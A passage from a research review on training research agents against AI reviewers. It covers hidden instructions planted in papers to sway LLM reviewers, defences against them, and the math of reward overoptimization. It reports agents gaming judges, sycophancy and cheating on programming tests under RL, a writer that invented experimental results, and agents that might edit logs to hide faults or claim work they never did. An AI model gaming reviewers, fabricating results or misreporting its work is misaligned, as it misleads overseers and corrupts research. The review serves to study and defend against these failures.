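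The benchmark also counted negative remarks, and even with the resistant models the count fell for roughly 30 to 40% of papers. This is weak evidence of whether the instruction softened their reviews, because random variation alone would lower the count in nearly half of cases.

Models that resist one kind of hidden instruction may still follow others. Wang and colleagues describe a test of hidden markers like those ICML used to catch reviewers who broke its ban on using language models. When the instruction was to include a particular random citation, 98.6% of machine-written reviews included it on average. Perhaps models have learned to refuse demands for praise but not requests that look harmless. If so, an instruction that influences the score indirectly could still work.

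### Penalties and defences

Venues treat hidden instructions as cheating. ICLR classified them as research misconduct in 2026, as did AISTATS. ICML rejects without review any paper that contains them. Rewriting that changes only a paper's presentation breaks no such rule, and most venues let authors use AI to improve their text.

Penalties deter people who have a reputation to lose, but an agent in training faces only the penalties its developer builds in, and applying them requires detecting the hidden instruction. The simplest technical defence compares the text a program extracts from the file with what appears on the page, and removes whatever a human reader couldn't see. This blocks the common forms of concealment, but it misses attacks through figures alone, which have also changed reviewers' scores, and visible sentences that oversell a result.

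A model can also check the paper for suspicious instructions before the review. Wang and colleagues describe a 2025 test in which a detection prompt caught many hidden instructions and brought scores back close to their original level. The prompt became less effective once the attacker could adapt to it. The same work showed that attackers could refine an instruction by watching the scores, and that the refined versions often worked on other reviewers too. Success against a fixed list of known attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence would hold up in training.

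SafeReview, a more recent method, trains the reviewer against an attacker that improves during training. It preserved the ranking of papers better than training on a fixed set of attacks did, and it wrongly blocked fewer papers than general-purpose detectors did. These results apply to the attackers in the experiment, and a different attacker could still succeed with a method that none of them tried.

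## What does selecting on a noisy and biased score do to quality?

Choosing the draft with the highest score usually raises quality even when the score is noisy and biased, though by less than the score suggests. Quality can fall if making a draft look better makes the research worse, or if a few drafts get very high scores they don't deserve.

### A model of best-of-n selection

Suppose an agent writes $n$ drafts and a judge gives each one a score

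$$S = Q + A + \varepsilon$$

Here $Q$ is the quality of the research. $A$ is the effect of features that the judge likes but that don't improve the research, such as a confident abstract. The noise $\varepsilon$ would be different if the judge scored the same draft again. In the simplest version, all three follow normal distributions (bell curves) centred on zero and vary independently. The standard deviation of the score is then

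$$\sigma_S = \sqrt{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

The expected quality of the winning draft follows in three steps:

1. Let $m_n$ be the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The winner's score is then $m_n\sigma_S$ on average.
2. Quality accounts for only part of a high score. Drafts with score $s$ have an average quality of $s\,\sigma_Q^2/\sigma_S^2$, so quality gets credit in proportion to its share of the variance.
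3. Putting the winner's average score into the second step gives

$$E[Q_{\text{winner}}] = m_n\,\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_S}$$

The liked features rise by the same expression with $\sigma_A^2$ on top. For 100 drafts, with the standard deviation of quality as the unit, the gains over an average draft are:

| What affects the score besides quality | Gain in quality | Gain in liked features |
|---|---|---|
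| Nothing | 2.51 | 0 |
| Noise with the same variance as quality, one judge | 1.77 | 0 |
| The same noise, average of four independent judges | 2.24 | 0 |
| Liked features with the same variance as quality, any number of judges who share the taste | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Liked features that vary three times as widely as quality | 0.79 | 7.1 |

When the noise is as large as the differences in quality, the winner is still 1.77 standard deviations better than an average draft. Averaging four judges divides the variance of the noise by four and recovers most of the loss. With 400 judgments, scoring 100 drafts four times each is better than scoring 400 drafts once each, which would give a gain of 2.10. A single human reviewer, with a reliability of about 0.3, would give a gain of at most 1.37, and only if reviewers' agreement reflected nothing but quality.

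If the extra variance comes from a taste that all the judges share, averaging leaves the gain at 1.77, because the average of four scores still contains all of $A$.

The last row is the most relevant to training. Human authors vary within a limited range in how boldly they write, but an agent can produce versions of a paper far outside it. The judge's scores correlate with quality at 0.71 when the features the judge rewards vary as much as quality does, but at 0.32 when those features vary three times as much, although the judge hasn't changed. A developer who validated the judge on ordinary papers would have seen only the 0.71 correlation.

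### The winner's score exaggerates the gain

The winning draft's score probably reflects good luck as well as good quality. With one judge and noise that varies as much as quality, the score is on average 3.55 above the mean, twice the true gain in quality. *Holdout Best-of-N* (2026) points out that with a noisy judge the top score can rise with $n$ even if all the candidates are equally good.

Scoring the winner again and reporting only the new score removes the inflation caused by noise, but not the inflation caused by bias. Suppose a draft's score is the sum of its quality, the judge's bias toward certain features, and noise, each with a variance of 1. On average, the highest-scoring of 100 drafts will score 4.34 above the mean at first and 2.90 above it when scored again. Only 1.45 of that 2.90 reflects quality. The rest comes from the judge's bias, and a developer could easily mistake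 it for better research.

Comparing all the drafts under the same conditions also reduces the inflation of the winner's score. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, examined 448 procedures for selecting language models and classifiers. With the total number of test items held fixed, the winner's score was markedly less inflated when every candidate was tested on the same items. The equivalent for drafts is to have the same judges read all of them, so that one judge's general harshness cancels out.

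### When appearance competes with research

In this model, selection never lowers quality, however strong the bias, because appealing drafts are no worse than the others. In practice, quality and appeal may compete for the same resources, as when an agent with a fixed computing budget has to choose between running another experiment and rewriting the paper again.

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) study this problem for jobs with several tasks in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. One of their examples is paying teachers by their students' test scores. This may make teachers work harder, but critics fear that they will neglect curiosity and writing skills, which the tests don't measure. Similarly, a factory that pays per item may get more items of lower quality. In their model, a worker divides limited attention between tasks, and a fixed wage can be better than paying for the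 measurable part alone. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for the tasks that compete with it for attention.

A fixed wage has no useful equivalent in reinforcement learning, because a model that gets the same reward for every draft learns nothing, whereas a teacher on a fixed salary still teaches. The advice to weaken the incentive is more applicable, since a developer can train for fewer steps or select from fewer drafts when much of what matters is not measured.

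The selection model can include this competition as a negative covariance $c$ between quality and liked features:

$$E[Q_{\text{winner}}] = m_n\,\frac{\sigma_Q^2 + c}{\sigma_S}, \qquad \sigma_S^2 = \sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_A^2 + 2c + \sigma_\varepsilon^2$$

The selected draft is worse on average than a random one when $c$ is less than $-\sigma_Q^2$. This can't happen if liked features vary only as widely as quality, because the correlation would have to be below −1. If they vary three times as widely, any correlation below −1/3 is enough. At that spread, with a correlation of −0.5 and no noise, the best-scoring of 100 drafts is on average 0.47 standard deviations of quality worse than an average draft, while its liked features are 7.1 of the same units above average. A moderate trade-off can therefore turn a small gain into a loss if the agent can vary appearance widely.

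### Rare, very large errors

Quality can also fall back without any such trade-off if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if a score is quality plus an independent error with a much heavier tail than quality, the average quality of drafts scoring above a threshold falls back to the average of all drafts as the threshold rises. This happens because an extreme score is then nearly always due to an extreme error. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, as with a normal distribution, average quality keeps rising with the threshold.

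*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) extends this to quality with an upper limit. As $n$ grows, the winner's quality approaches that limit if the errors are independent and normal. It plateaus if they follow the somewhat heavier-tailed Laplace distribution, and eventually falls back to the average if they are heavy-tailed.

Review forms have a top score, so errors can't be arbitrarily large. But a rare trick that always gets the top score has the same effect. Suppose one draft in 1,000 contains such a trick, no other draft gets the top score, and the drafts with the trick are of average quality. The judge's noise again has the same variance as quality.

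| Number of drafts | Chance that at least one contains the trick | Expected quality of the winner | Expected quality if the trick didn't exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.60 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.84 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.00 | 2.72 |

A test with 10 drafts would almost certainly miss the problem. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that a defect affecting only the top fraction $\delta$ of scores has little effect until $n$ approaches $1/\delta$.

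Even normally distributed errors can be harmful if their size depends on quality. Gui and colleagues show that if the noise is largest for the worst work, selecting by score can do worse than choosing at random, because the highest scores then go to bad drafts. In one simulation where selection failed, the judge still ranked 83% of pairs correctly. This could happen with research if judges agree about modest, careful papers but disagree widely about impressive-looking nonsense.

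It is less clear how common such errors are in practice. Kwa and colleagues had one reward model score 16,000 outputs from a chatbot, and the scores looked roughly normal. This suggests that the errors were light-tailed, but it doesn't show that they were independent of quality. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using up to 32 answers per question. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in programming, the highest-scoring eighth of the answers was correct less often than average. In the worst of these, selection lowered the share of correct programs by 17 percentage points. Reward models that ranked answers poorly overall were the most likely to fail in this way.

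These results are mildly reassuring about small-scale selection, but they don't rule out failures when selecting from more than 32 answers. The check also requires knowing which answers are correct, and for most research papers nobody has that information in time.

### What happened with reward models

The best-known measurements of this problem are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It compared pairs of chatbot answers, and smaller reward models learned to predict its choices. When they optimized answers against a small model, that model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

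They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the original one. For best-of-n selection it is

$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the gain in the gold score closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

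where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted for each reward model and method. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

The best-of-n formula peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. Because $d$ grows very slowly with $n$, the gain shrinks slowly after the peak as more drafts are added. If the peak came at 100 drafts, the gain would disappear only at about 5 million. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the original model, since each update starts from the already changed model. It also needed more divergence than best-of-n for the same effect, so the two can't be compared by $d$ alone.

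Larger reward models and more training data raised the gold score and reduced the decline. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

Independent normal noise can't explain the decline, because under the rule in step 2 a higher score always means higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the decline to answers unlike the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, for example, the model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Kwa and colleagues also suspect that the errors depended on quality, because the reward models they tested looked light-tailed. A judge trained on published papers could similarly keep rewarding additional experiments after they stop improving a paper.

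*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found similar curves for methods that train a language model directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these results, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Correcting for length didn't eliminate overoptimization.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much gain a given amount of preference data can support. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as

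$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. They tested the dependence on $M$ with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 answers per question. The predicted curve fitted well, although for the smallest reward models a plain logarithm fitted about equally well. If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%. Archives of reviews could grow a great deal without making much more optimization worthwhile.

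Aouad and colleagues compare reward optimization to choosing among independent normal variables with noisy feedback, which is close to the selection model above. But in both their experiment and Gao and colleagues', the gold standard is a reward model, so the curves show how far a learned judge departs from the judge it imitates. If the imitated judge were a panel of human reviewers who all liked confident abstracts, confidence would raise the gold score as if it were quality, and the curve would not show that bias.

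### Why shared bias is worse than noise

An error counts as noise only if it changes from one judgment to the next. A reviewer's fondness for long proofs is noise if a different person reviews each draft, but if the same person reviews all of them, it is a consistent preference that the agent can learn to satisfy. Using a single language model with a fixed prompt is like having the same person review every draft. Averaging several runs reduces the randomness between them but doesn't remove the bias they share.

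Adding other judges helps to the extent that their tastes differ, and language models' errors in judging papers tend to coincide. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, compared training against one reward model with training against the average of several. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Behaviour | Before reinforcement learning | After training on one reward model | After training on an average of several |
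|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees) | 34.1% | 67.6% | 49.8% |
| Average length in a test of length bias | 142 tokens | 341 tokens | 219 tokens |
| Cheating on programming tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 40.6% |

Averaging removed 53% of the increase in sycophancy, 61% of the increase in length and 31% of the increase in cheating. Some of these reductions may reflect weaker optimization, because the model's helpfulness score in the sycophancy test also fell, from 79.2 to 66.9. A related method looks for disagreement between reward models. Beigi and colleagues attribute its weakness to biases that the models share from their training data.

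Trusting the judges who agree most can make this worse. Zhang and colleagues combined 42 scoring rules for their puzzle-solving programs and gave more weight to rules that agreed with the rest. They acknowledge that this method can't distinguish an accurate majority from a group of rules that share the same error.

Changing a system's vocabulary can be enough to raise its score from a judge. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes an AI system whose developers repeatedly revised its prompt to get better results from an AI judge. One revision adopted the vocabulary the judge favored, and the pass rate for the system's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but its precision in identifying defects did not change.

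Repeated training widens the difference between the effects of noise and bias. Suppose that in each round the agent writes four drafts and learns to write like the highest-scoring one, so that the next round starts from that draft's quality and features, with the same variation as before. With a perfect judge, quality rises by 10.3 standard deviations after ten rounds. If the judge's noise varies as much as quality does, quality rises by 7.3, and about four more rounds make up the difference. Noise doesn't accumulate because the luck behind each win doesn't carry over to the next round. If the judge instead rewards features that vary three times as widely as quality, ten rounds raise quality by 3.3 and those features by 29. Extra rounds can still raise quality, but each one adds nine times as much to the features as to quality.

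## What have research agents optimized against reviewers learned to produce?

Agents optimized against AI reviewers have learned to produce papers and ideas that those reviewers score higher. In a few small studies, people judged the results less favourably. In the clearest case, an AI reviewer scored an agent's best papers above papers accepted at leading conferences, but human experts scored the same agent papers below ordinary submissions.

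### How CycleResearcher learned from review scores

Weng and colleagues used CycleReviewer, their model trained on ICLR 2024 reviews, to supply the reward for a second model, CycleResearcher, which writes machine-learning papers. They first taught three open language models, with 12, 72 and 123 billion parameters, to imitate 12,696 accepted papers from major conferences. They then trained these models on review scores in repeated rounds:

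1. The writing model received the reference list of a recent paper and wrote three new papers based on those references.
2. CycleReviewer scored all three.
3. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring papers formed a preference pair.
4. Training on these pairs made papers like the winners more likely and papers like the losers less likely.
5. The updated model wrote the papers for the next round.

For one pair, step 4 reduces the loss

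$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Here $x$ is the reference list, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the winning and losing papers, $|y|$ is a paper's length, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes that paper. $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are constants. The scores affect the loss only by determining which paper wins, so a lead of 0.1 points has the same effect as a lead of 2 points.

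CycleResearcher ran no experiments during training. Weng and colleagues state openly that they had it invent its results to save time. They also give one example with real experiments, for which another model wrote and ran the code. The reviewer read only the text, so an invented improvement could earn the same reward as a real one, and the writer could exaggerate it with no extra work.

### Higher scores from the model, lower ones from experts

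CycleReviewer gave these average scores out of 10:

| Papers | Average score |
|---|---|
| CycleResearcher (12 billion parameters), best of 100 | 7.02 |
| Human papers accepted at conferences | 5.69 |
| CycleResearcher, one paper | 5.36 |
| Human preprints from September 2024 | 5.24 |
| CycleResearcher before training on scores | 5.12 |
| The AI Scientist | 4.31 |

CycleResearcher tests fairly weak training followed by strong selection. Training on scores added 0.24 points, while choosing the best of 100 papers added 1.66. If scores follow a bell curve, the second gain implies a standard deviation of about 0.66. Choosing the better of two papers would then add about 0.37 points, more than the training did.

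Three experts in language technology then each rated ten of the selected CycleResearcher papers and ten by the AI Scientist. They gave CycleResearcher an average of 4.8 and the AI Scientist 3.6. ICLR's reviewers gave 2024 submissions an average of 5.5 and accepted papers 6.4.

CycleReviewer scored the selected papers 1.3 points above accepted ones, whereas the experts rated them 1.6 points below accepted ICLR papers. The experts may have been stricter than ICLR's reviewers, but they rated no human-written papers for comparison. If they were 0.7 points stricter, the selected papers would be as good as an average submission. They would have to be about 2.9 points stricter for CycleReviewer's scores to be right.

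The experts also didn't rate any unselected CycleResearcher papers, so we can't tell whether choosing the best of 100 improved the papers. They gave CycleResearcher a higher average soundness score than the AI Scientist, 2.6 versus 2.2 on a four-point scale, even though the AI Scientist had run its experiments and CycleResearcher had made up its results.

### A second judge trained on the same conference

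Weng and colleagues acknowledge that a writer could learn to exploit the reviewer, for example by repeating patterns that it scores too highly. To test for this, they trained a second reviewer on the 782 ICLR papers held out from the first. It gave CycleResearcher an average score of 5.29, compared with 5.36 from the original. (The text gives the difference as 0.14, but these figures differ by 0.07.) They conclude that CycleResearcher learned real research skills.

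The test is too weak to support that conclusion. It used single papers, whose scores training had barely raised, rather than the best-of-100 papers, where any exploitation should be largest. It also lacks the second reviewer's score for the writer before training. If both reviewers are equally strict, a drop of 0.07 is 29% of the gain from training, and a drop of 0.14 is 58%.

The two reviewers are also too similar, because both started from the same language model and were trained on reviews from the same conference and year. Neither could detect that the results were invented. If ICLR reviewers overrated confident abstracts in 2024, both models probably learned to do so, and a writer that exploited this would score well with both.

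### Judges can agree about papers and disagree about edits

Two judges that rank existing papers similarly may still reward different changes to a paper. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested this with three programs that predict whether ICLR will accept a paper. One is a simple classifier based on word frequencies and features such as length. The other two are versions of the same small language model, one trained on ICLR papers and the other on papers from several conferences.

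A language model rewrote single paragraphs to make them more convincing without changing their facts or the strength of their claims. After automatic checks, 3,321 rewrites of 198 papers remained. Yang and Wang compared how the predictors ranked the original papers, and then how they ranked the rewrites of each paper by the change in score:

| Predictors | Correlation on papers | Average correlation on edits |
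|---|---|---|
| Classifier and ICLR model | 0.72 | −0.01 |
| Classifier and multi-conference model | 0.48 | −0.02 |
| ICLR model and multi-conference model | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The two language models' scores agreed fairly well on which papers were better but hardly at all on which edits helped. Using one model to choose the best of five rewrites gave no measurable advantage on the other model's score.

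The edits typically changed a paper's score by only 1.0 to 1.4 points out of 100, and adding a single space changed it about half as much. But random sensitivity probably isn't the whole explanation. Each model ranked the edits similarly after an extra space (correlations of about 0.75), and the two language models agreed somewhat (0.23) when Yang and Wang scrambled whole paragraphs instead.

A similar gap may exist for larger revisions. Yang and Wang cite an experiment by Zongrui Yang and colleagues in which two LLM reviewers' scores correlated at 0.80 across papers, but their score gains for the same revisions correlated at only 0.09 to 0.42. But when Yang, Sha and colleagues repeatedly revised whole papers to raise one reviewer's score, other reviewers' scores rose too. Perhaps judges respond similarly to broad changes, such as a bolder account of the contribution, but differently to small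 changes of wording.

In reinforcement learning, the agent usually learns from differences between several attempts at the same task, so the judge has to identify which draft of a project is better. Validating a judge on existing papers tests whether it can distinguish a strong project from a weak one, and a judge can do that well but still be poor at comparing drafts of the same project.

### Ideas rewarded for predicted citations

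Tong and colleagues used citations instead of review scores. They built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had clearly more citations, and trained models to pick that paper from the titles and abstracts. Their 30-billion-parameter judge picked correctly whichever paper came first for 82.7% of test pairs, up from 69.7% before training. GPT-5.4 did so for 81.6%.

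They then used a smaller judge with 4 billion parameters to train models that propose follow-up ideas to a published paper. Each model wrote a group of $G$ ideas, and the judge compared every idea with every other. The reward for idea $i$ was its share of wins,

$$r_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} s_{ij}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is 1 if idea $i$ beats idea $j$ and 0 otherwise.

Three other language models compared the ideas and, by majority vote, preferred the trained 30-billion-parameter model's idea to the original model's for 81.5% of the test papers. When the reward came from a judge that had never trained on citations, the figure was still 73.0%. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on training the judge on citations. It could come from better ideas, or from features of an abstract that language models in general tend to rate highly.

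No one carried out the ideas, so the experiment shows only that other language models predicted they would have more impact. The judge saw mainly titles and abstracts, which for a proposed idea contain claims about what the work would achieve but no results.

Citations may not be a very independent reward either. The 30-billion-parameter judge also picked the paper with better ICLR reviews in 88.5% of pairs. This was an easy test, because the pairs came from the top and bottom tenth of each year's papers, but the result suggests that predicted citations and review scores reward some of the same features.

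### Ideas tailored to one judge

*TIGER* (November 2026) includes a direct human check. Two PhD researchers and three language models each rated 2,000 research ideas. For each rater, *TIGER* trained a separate reward model on the ratings, then used it to train a small language model to propose ideas suited to that rater's taste.

In blind comparisons with ideas from the older model GPT-4.1, one researcher preferred the tailored idea in 19 of 30 cases and the other in 17 of 30. A split at least as uneven as the combined 36 of 60 would occur by chance about 16% of the time, so the result is compatible with a modest improvement or none.

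The results are clearer for language-model raters. Each rater compared ideas from the model tailored to it with ideas from a model tailored to one of the other two raters, after a neutral rewrite had removed promotional wording. In all six comparisons, the rater favoured its own model's ideas, choosing them between 63% and 97% of the time. So the models learned preferences specific to their own raters, and not only for promotional wording.

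The language models' preferences were still more similar to each other than to the researchers'. A reward model trained on one language model's ratings correctly ordered 76–91% of another language model's pairs, but only 46–67% of the researchers' pairs. Reward models trained on the researchers' ratings correctly ordered about 75% of each other's pairs. Part of this gap may arise because the language models scored several separate criteria, while the researchers gave one overall rating.

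To limit reward hacking, the full reward subtracts penalties that a separate quality judge assigns for faults such as presenting expected outcomes as established results. The developers tested the system without this judge, optimizing a model for a learned copy of the taste of GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the language-model raters. Terra preferred the full system's idea in 69 of 76 cases. When the developers instead removed the taste reward and kept the quality judge, Terra preferred the full system's idea in only 51. Optimizing for the copy of Terra's taste without the quality checks thus produced ideas that Terra usually rejected, which resembles the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured in chatbots.

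*TIGER* also mentions EvoIdeator, another system for research ideas, which uses feedback from checklists in reinforcement learning.

### When reviewers adapt too

In all these experiments, the judge stayed fixed while the agent learned. At a real conference, reviewers also respond to what authors submit. Liu and colleagues' theoretical model describes how authors and reviewers could respond to each other.

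In their main illustrative example, an acceptance is worth 1 to an author, an exploratory paper costs 0.2 to produce and an acceptance-oriented one costs 0.1. Careful reviewers accept 65% of exploratory papers and 45% of the others, and superficial reviewers do the reverse. If $y$ is the share of superficial reviews, an author's extra payoff from aiming at acceptance is

$$D_{\text{author}} = \underbrace{(0.2 - 0.1)}_{\text{cost saved}} + \underbrace{(0.45 + 0.2y) - (0.65 - 0.2y)}_{\text{difference in chance of acceptance}} = -0.1 + 0.4y$$

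Authors therefore gain from aiming at acceptance once more than a quarter of reviews are superficial, and reviewers gain from writing superficial reviews once more than half of authors aim at acceptance. The share of authors aiming at acceptance, $x$, changes at the rate $x(1-x)D_{\text{author}}$, and reviewers adapt in the same way. When both groups adapt equally fast, about a third of the starting points tested lead to the careful outcome (only exploratory research and careful reviews), and the rest lead to the superficial one.

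AI agents could upset this balance by reducing the effort that one kind of research takes. If acceptance-oriented papers took no effort and exploratory ones still took 0.2, the threshold would fall from a quarter to zero. Doubling the number of acceptance-oriented papers an author can write also removes the careful outcome. If agents reduced the effort for both kinds by the same amount, the threshold would not change.

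Both outcomes have the same acceptance rate, but the scientific value of accepted work is 0.39 per submission in the superficial outcome, compared with 0.65 in the other. The difference comes from assuming that an acceptance-oriented paper is worth 0.6 times as much as an exploratory one. If it were worth 1.2 times as much, the superficial outcome would have the higher value, at 0.78. The model therefore shows that counting publications would not detect a loss of scientific value, but not that such a loss would occur.

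### Which traits would training select?

None of these training experiments measured how the agents' claims or writing style changed. Most predictions about what such agents would learn therefore rest on how judges react to altered papers:

| Trait | Basis | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Features that one particular judge likes | Shown by training | Language-model raters preferred ideas tailored to themselves |
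| More stress on the evidence | Inferred from judge sensitivity | Rewrites that stressed the evidence raised scores, and those that played it down lowered them |
| Bolder claims of novelty | Inferred from judge sensitivity | Bolder claims raised scores and modest ones lowered them |
| Impressive results that the reader can't verify | Inferred from judge sensitivity | AI reviewers accepted many fabricated papers, especially those claiming extraordinary gains |
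| Uniform style | Conjectured | One automated rewrite made papers slightly more alike |
| Familiar topics | Conjectured | Some judges give little credit for novelty |

It is only a conjecture that optimizing against reviewers makes style uniform, because the similarity may have come from the models that did the rewriting rather than from how the judges scored. CycleReviewer also seems to penalize repetition. When Weng and colleagues left out a part of the training that stabilizes the writer, its papers became repetitive and full of errors, and their average score fell to 4.91.

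The evidence that agents would favour familiar topics is also indirect. Liu and colleagues cite a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals in which human evaluators were more likely to select proposals that people had rated as novel, while GPT-4o was not. If a judge neither rewards nor penalizes novelty, an agent has no reason to accept the higher risk of failure that comes with a new question. Rewarding predicted citations could have a similar effect by favouring popular subjects. In one example from Tong and colleagues, the judge correctly chose a paper partly because its topic, optimization algorithms, seemed likely to stay relevant for longer. But training also improved the judge's accuracy on pairs of papers about closely related topics, so it learned more than which topics to prefer.

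CycleResearcher invented its data because its developers told it to, so it doesn't show that an agent able to run experiments would learn to fake them. But existing systems would do little to stop such an agent from faking results. Ding and colleagues examined nine systems that feed their results back into further research without human help. Seven checked results only by rerunning their own procedures, and one claimed a check that no outsider had confirmed. Only one had an externally validated check inside the loop, and it predates language-model agents.

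## What makes a research judge harder to game?

The most promising remedies give the judge evidence that an agent can't produce just by writing well, such as execution records, a rerun of the experiment or a test on hidden data. Panels and checklists make scores more consistent, and human audits can reveal gaming that the judge misses.

### Checking code and logs

In an audit of two research systems, cited by Liu and colleagues, access to code and logs raised an AI auditor's accuracy from 53.7% to 81.5%. The auditor looked for four faults: poorly chosen benchmarks, leaked test data, misused metrics and results picked after the fact. Half of the test cases contained a fault, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The gain is also large in the figures that Wang and colleagues give for the study (55% to 82%) and in another version of it (51.4% to 74.0%).

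The auditor still made many mistakes. In the version with the lower figures, it caught 78% of the faulty projects when it had the records, but also flagged 30% of the sound ones. If a tenth of all projects were faulty, only about 22% of those it flagged would actually be faulty.

The researchers had inserted some of the faults by hand, and nobody had trained the research systems to get past the auditor. An agent trained to do so might learn to edit its logs to hide problems, so the records should come from software it can't change. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial safeguard in a system that wrote 166 machine-learning papers without human help. Software outside the agent gives it one experiment at a time, keeps the progress record and checks that the outputs are complete.

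*Scientist One* requires every claim in a paper to be traceable to its evidence. Its developers audited 60 papers from four research systems and found at least one failure in every comparison system.

### Rerunning the experiments

A judge can use logs to check what an agent ran, but needs a rerun to check whether someone else gets the same number. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could reproduce results from 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. For each paper, it set one result, a tolerance and a computing budget in advance. Claude Sonnet 5 then graded the logs and outputs, treating the agent's own report as unverified. Copying the number from the paper scored zero. The model's verdicts on which runs had succeeded agreed well with human graders' (F1 of 0.82).

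The best of four agents reproduced 41% of the papers whose authors had released code, data and trained models. The best rate was 27% when the agent had to train the model itself and 15% when it also had to write the code.

At these rates, a failed reproduction is weak evidence against a paper. Suppose 80 of 100 papers with full releases are sound, and an agent reproduces 41 of those and none of the others. A developer who penalized every failed reproduction would then penalize 39 sound papers and 20 unsound ones. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average, so the agents often gave up early. Stronger agents than these four would reduce the problem.

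A successful rerun is more informative, but it confirms only the reported number. If researchers tune AdamW badly and then report that their own optimizer is twice as fast, rerunning their code will reproduce the twofold speedup. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) makes the same point about automatic checks in general, which certify only what they test, not the author's claim. In its trial of tools for checking mathematics and statistics, one reading of an ambiguous claim was provable and another was false, so someone still had to decide which reading the author meant.

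### Panels and repeated runs

A panel of different models makes it harder for an agent to exploit one judge's quirks. The choice of judge can greatly affect the ratings. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a study of a system called AI-Researcher in which one judging model rated 13.6% of the system's papers as comparable to human work, while another rated 81.8% as comparable.

Averaging judges' scores can't remove a preference they all share. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, eight models together were worth only about three human reviewers. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) found the same limit in simulations of AI-assisted research, where higher output offset random noise, but errors became correlated and blind spots became shared.

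Repeated runs of one model are more useful for finding errors than for averaging scores. On the SPOT benchmark of flawed papers, models rarely found the same error twice. If a model has a 40% chance of noticing an error in each independent run, at least one of three runs will find it 78% of the time. Three runs also produce three sets of false alarms, so this works best when there is another way to check each reported error, such as rerunning the code.

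### Checklists

A checklist replaces the vague question of how good a paper is with narrower questions that have clearer answers. For *Into the Unknown*, ten scientists proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and stated the conditions for success. A model drafted checklists from these conditions, and the scientists made 112 edits to them. A separate integrity checklist included checks such as whether the numbers in the paper matched the logs.

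Nine agents wrote 135 follow-up papers. None met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agent had never done or reported numbers that contradicted the records. Grading took about 28 minutes per paper, which is fast enough to choose among finished papers but slow for a training run that needs 100,000 scores.

Even with a checklist, Claude Opus 5.5's four runs agreed on the overall grade for only 57.7% of submissions, against 86.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Part of the reason may be that a paper passes only if it passes every item. If a grader wrongly fails 2% of correct items, a flawless paper with 30 items will pass only

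$$0.98^{30} \approx 55\%$$

of the time.

Checklists are also better at showing whether a paper did what was asked than whether the research was worth doing. The checklist verdicts matched all 41 expert judgments of whether a paper had followed the requested direction, but only 69% of expert judgments about quality and impact.

The all-or-nothing rule would make a poor training reward because all 135 papers would have received the same score of zero. A developer could instead reward the share of items passed, but an agent could then earn reward by passing the easy items while neglecting the most important one.

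Writing checklists by hand for thousands of tasks would be expensive. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) instead used one model to propose grading items for each source paper and another to check them against written guidelines, then kept the ten best items per research goal. Quality scores rose after this filtering, but this was almost inevitable because the filter selected items by those same scores.

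### Human audits of a random sample

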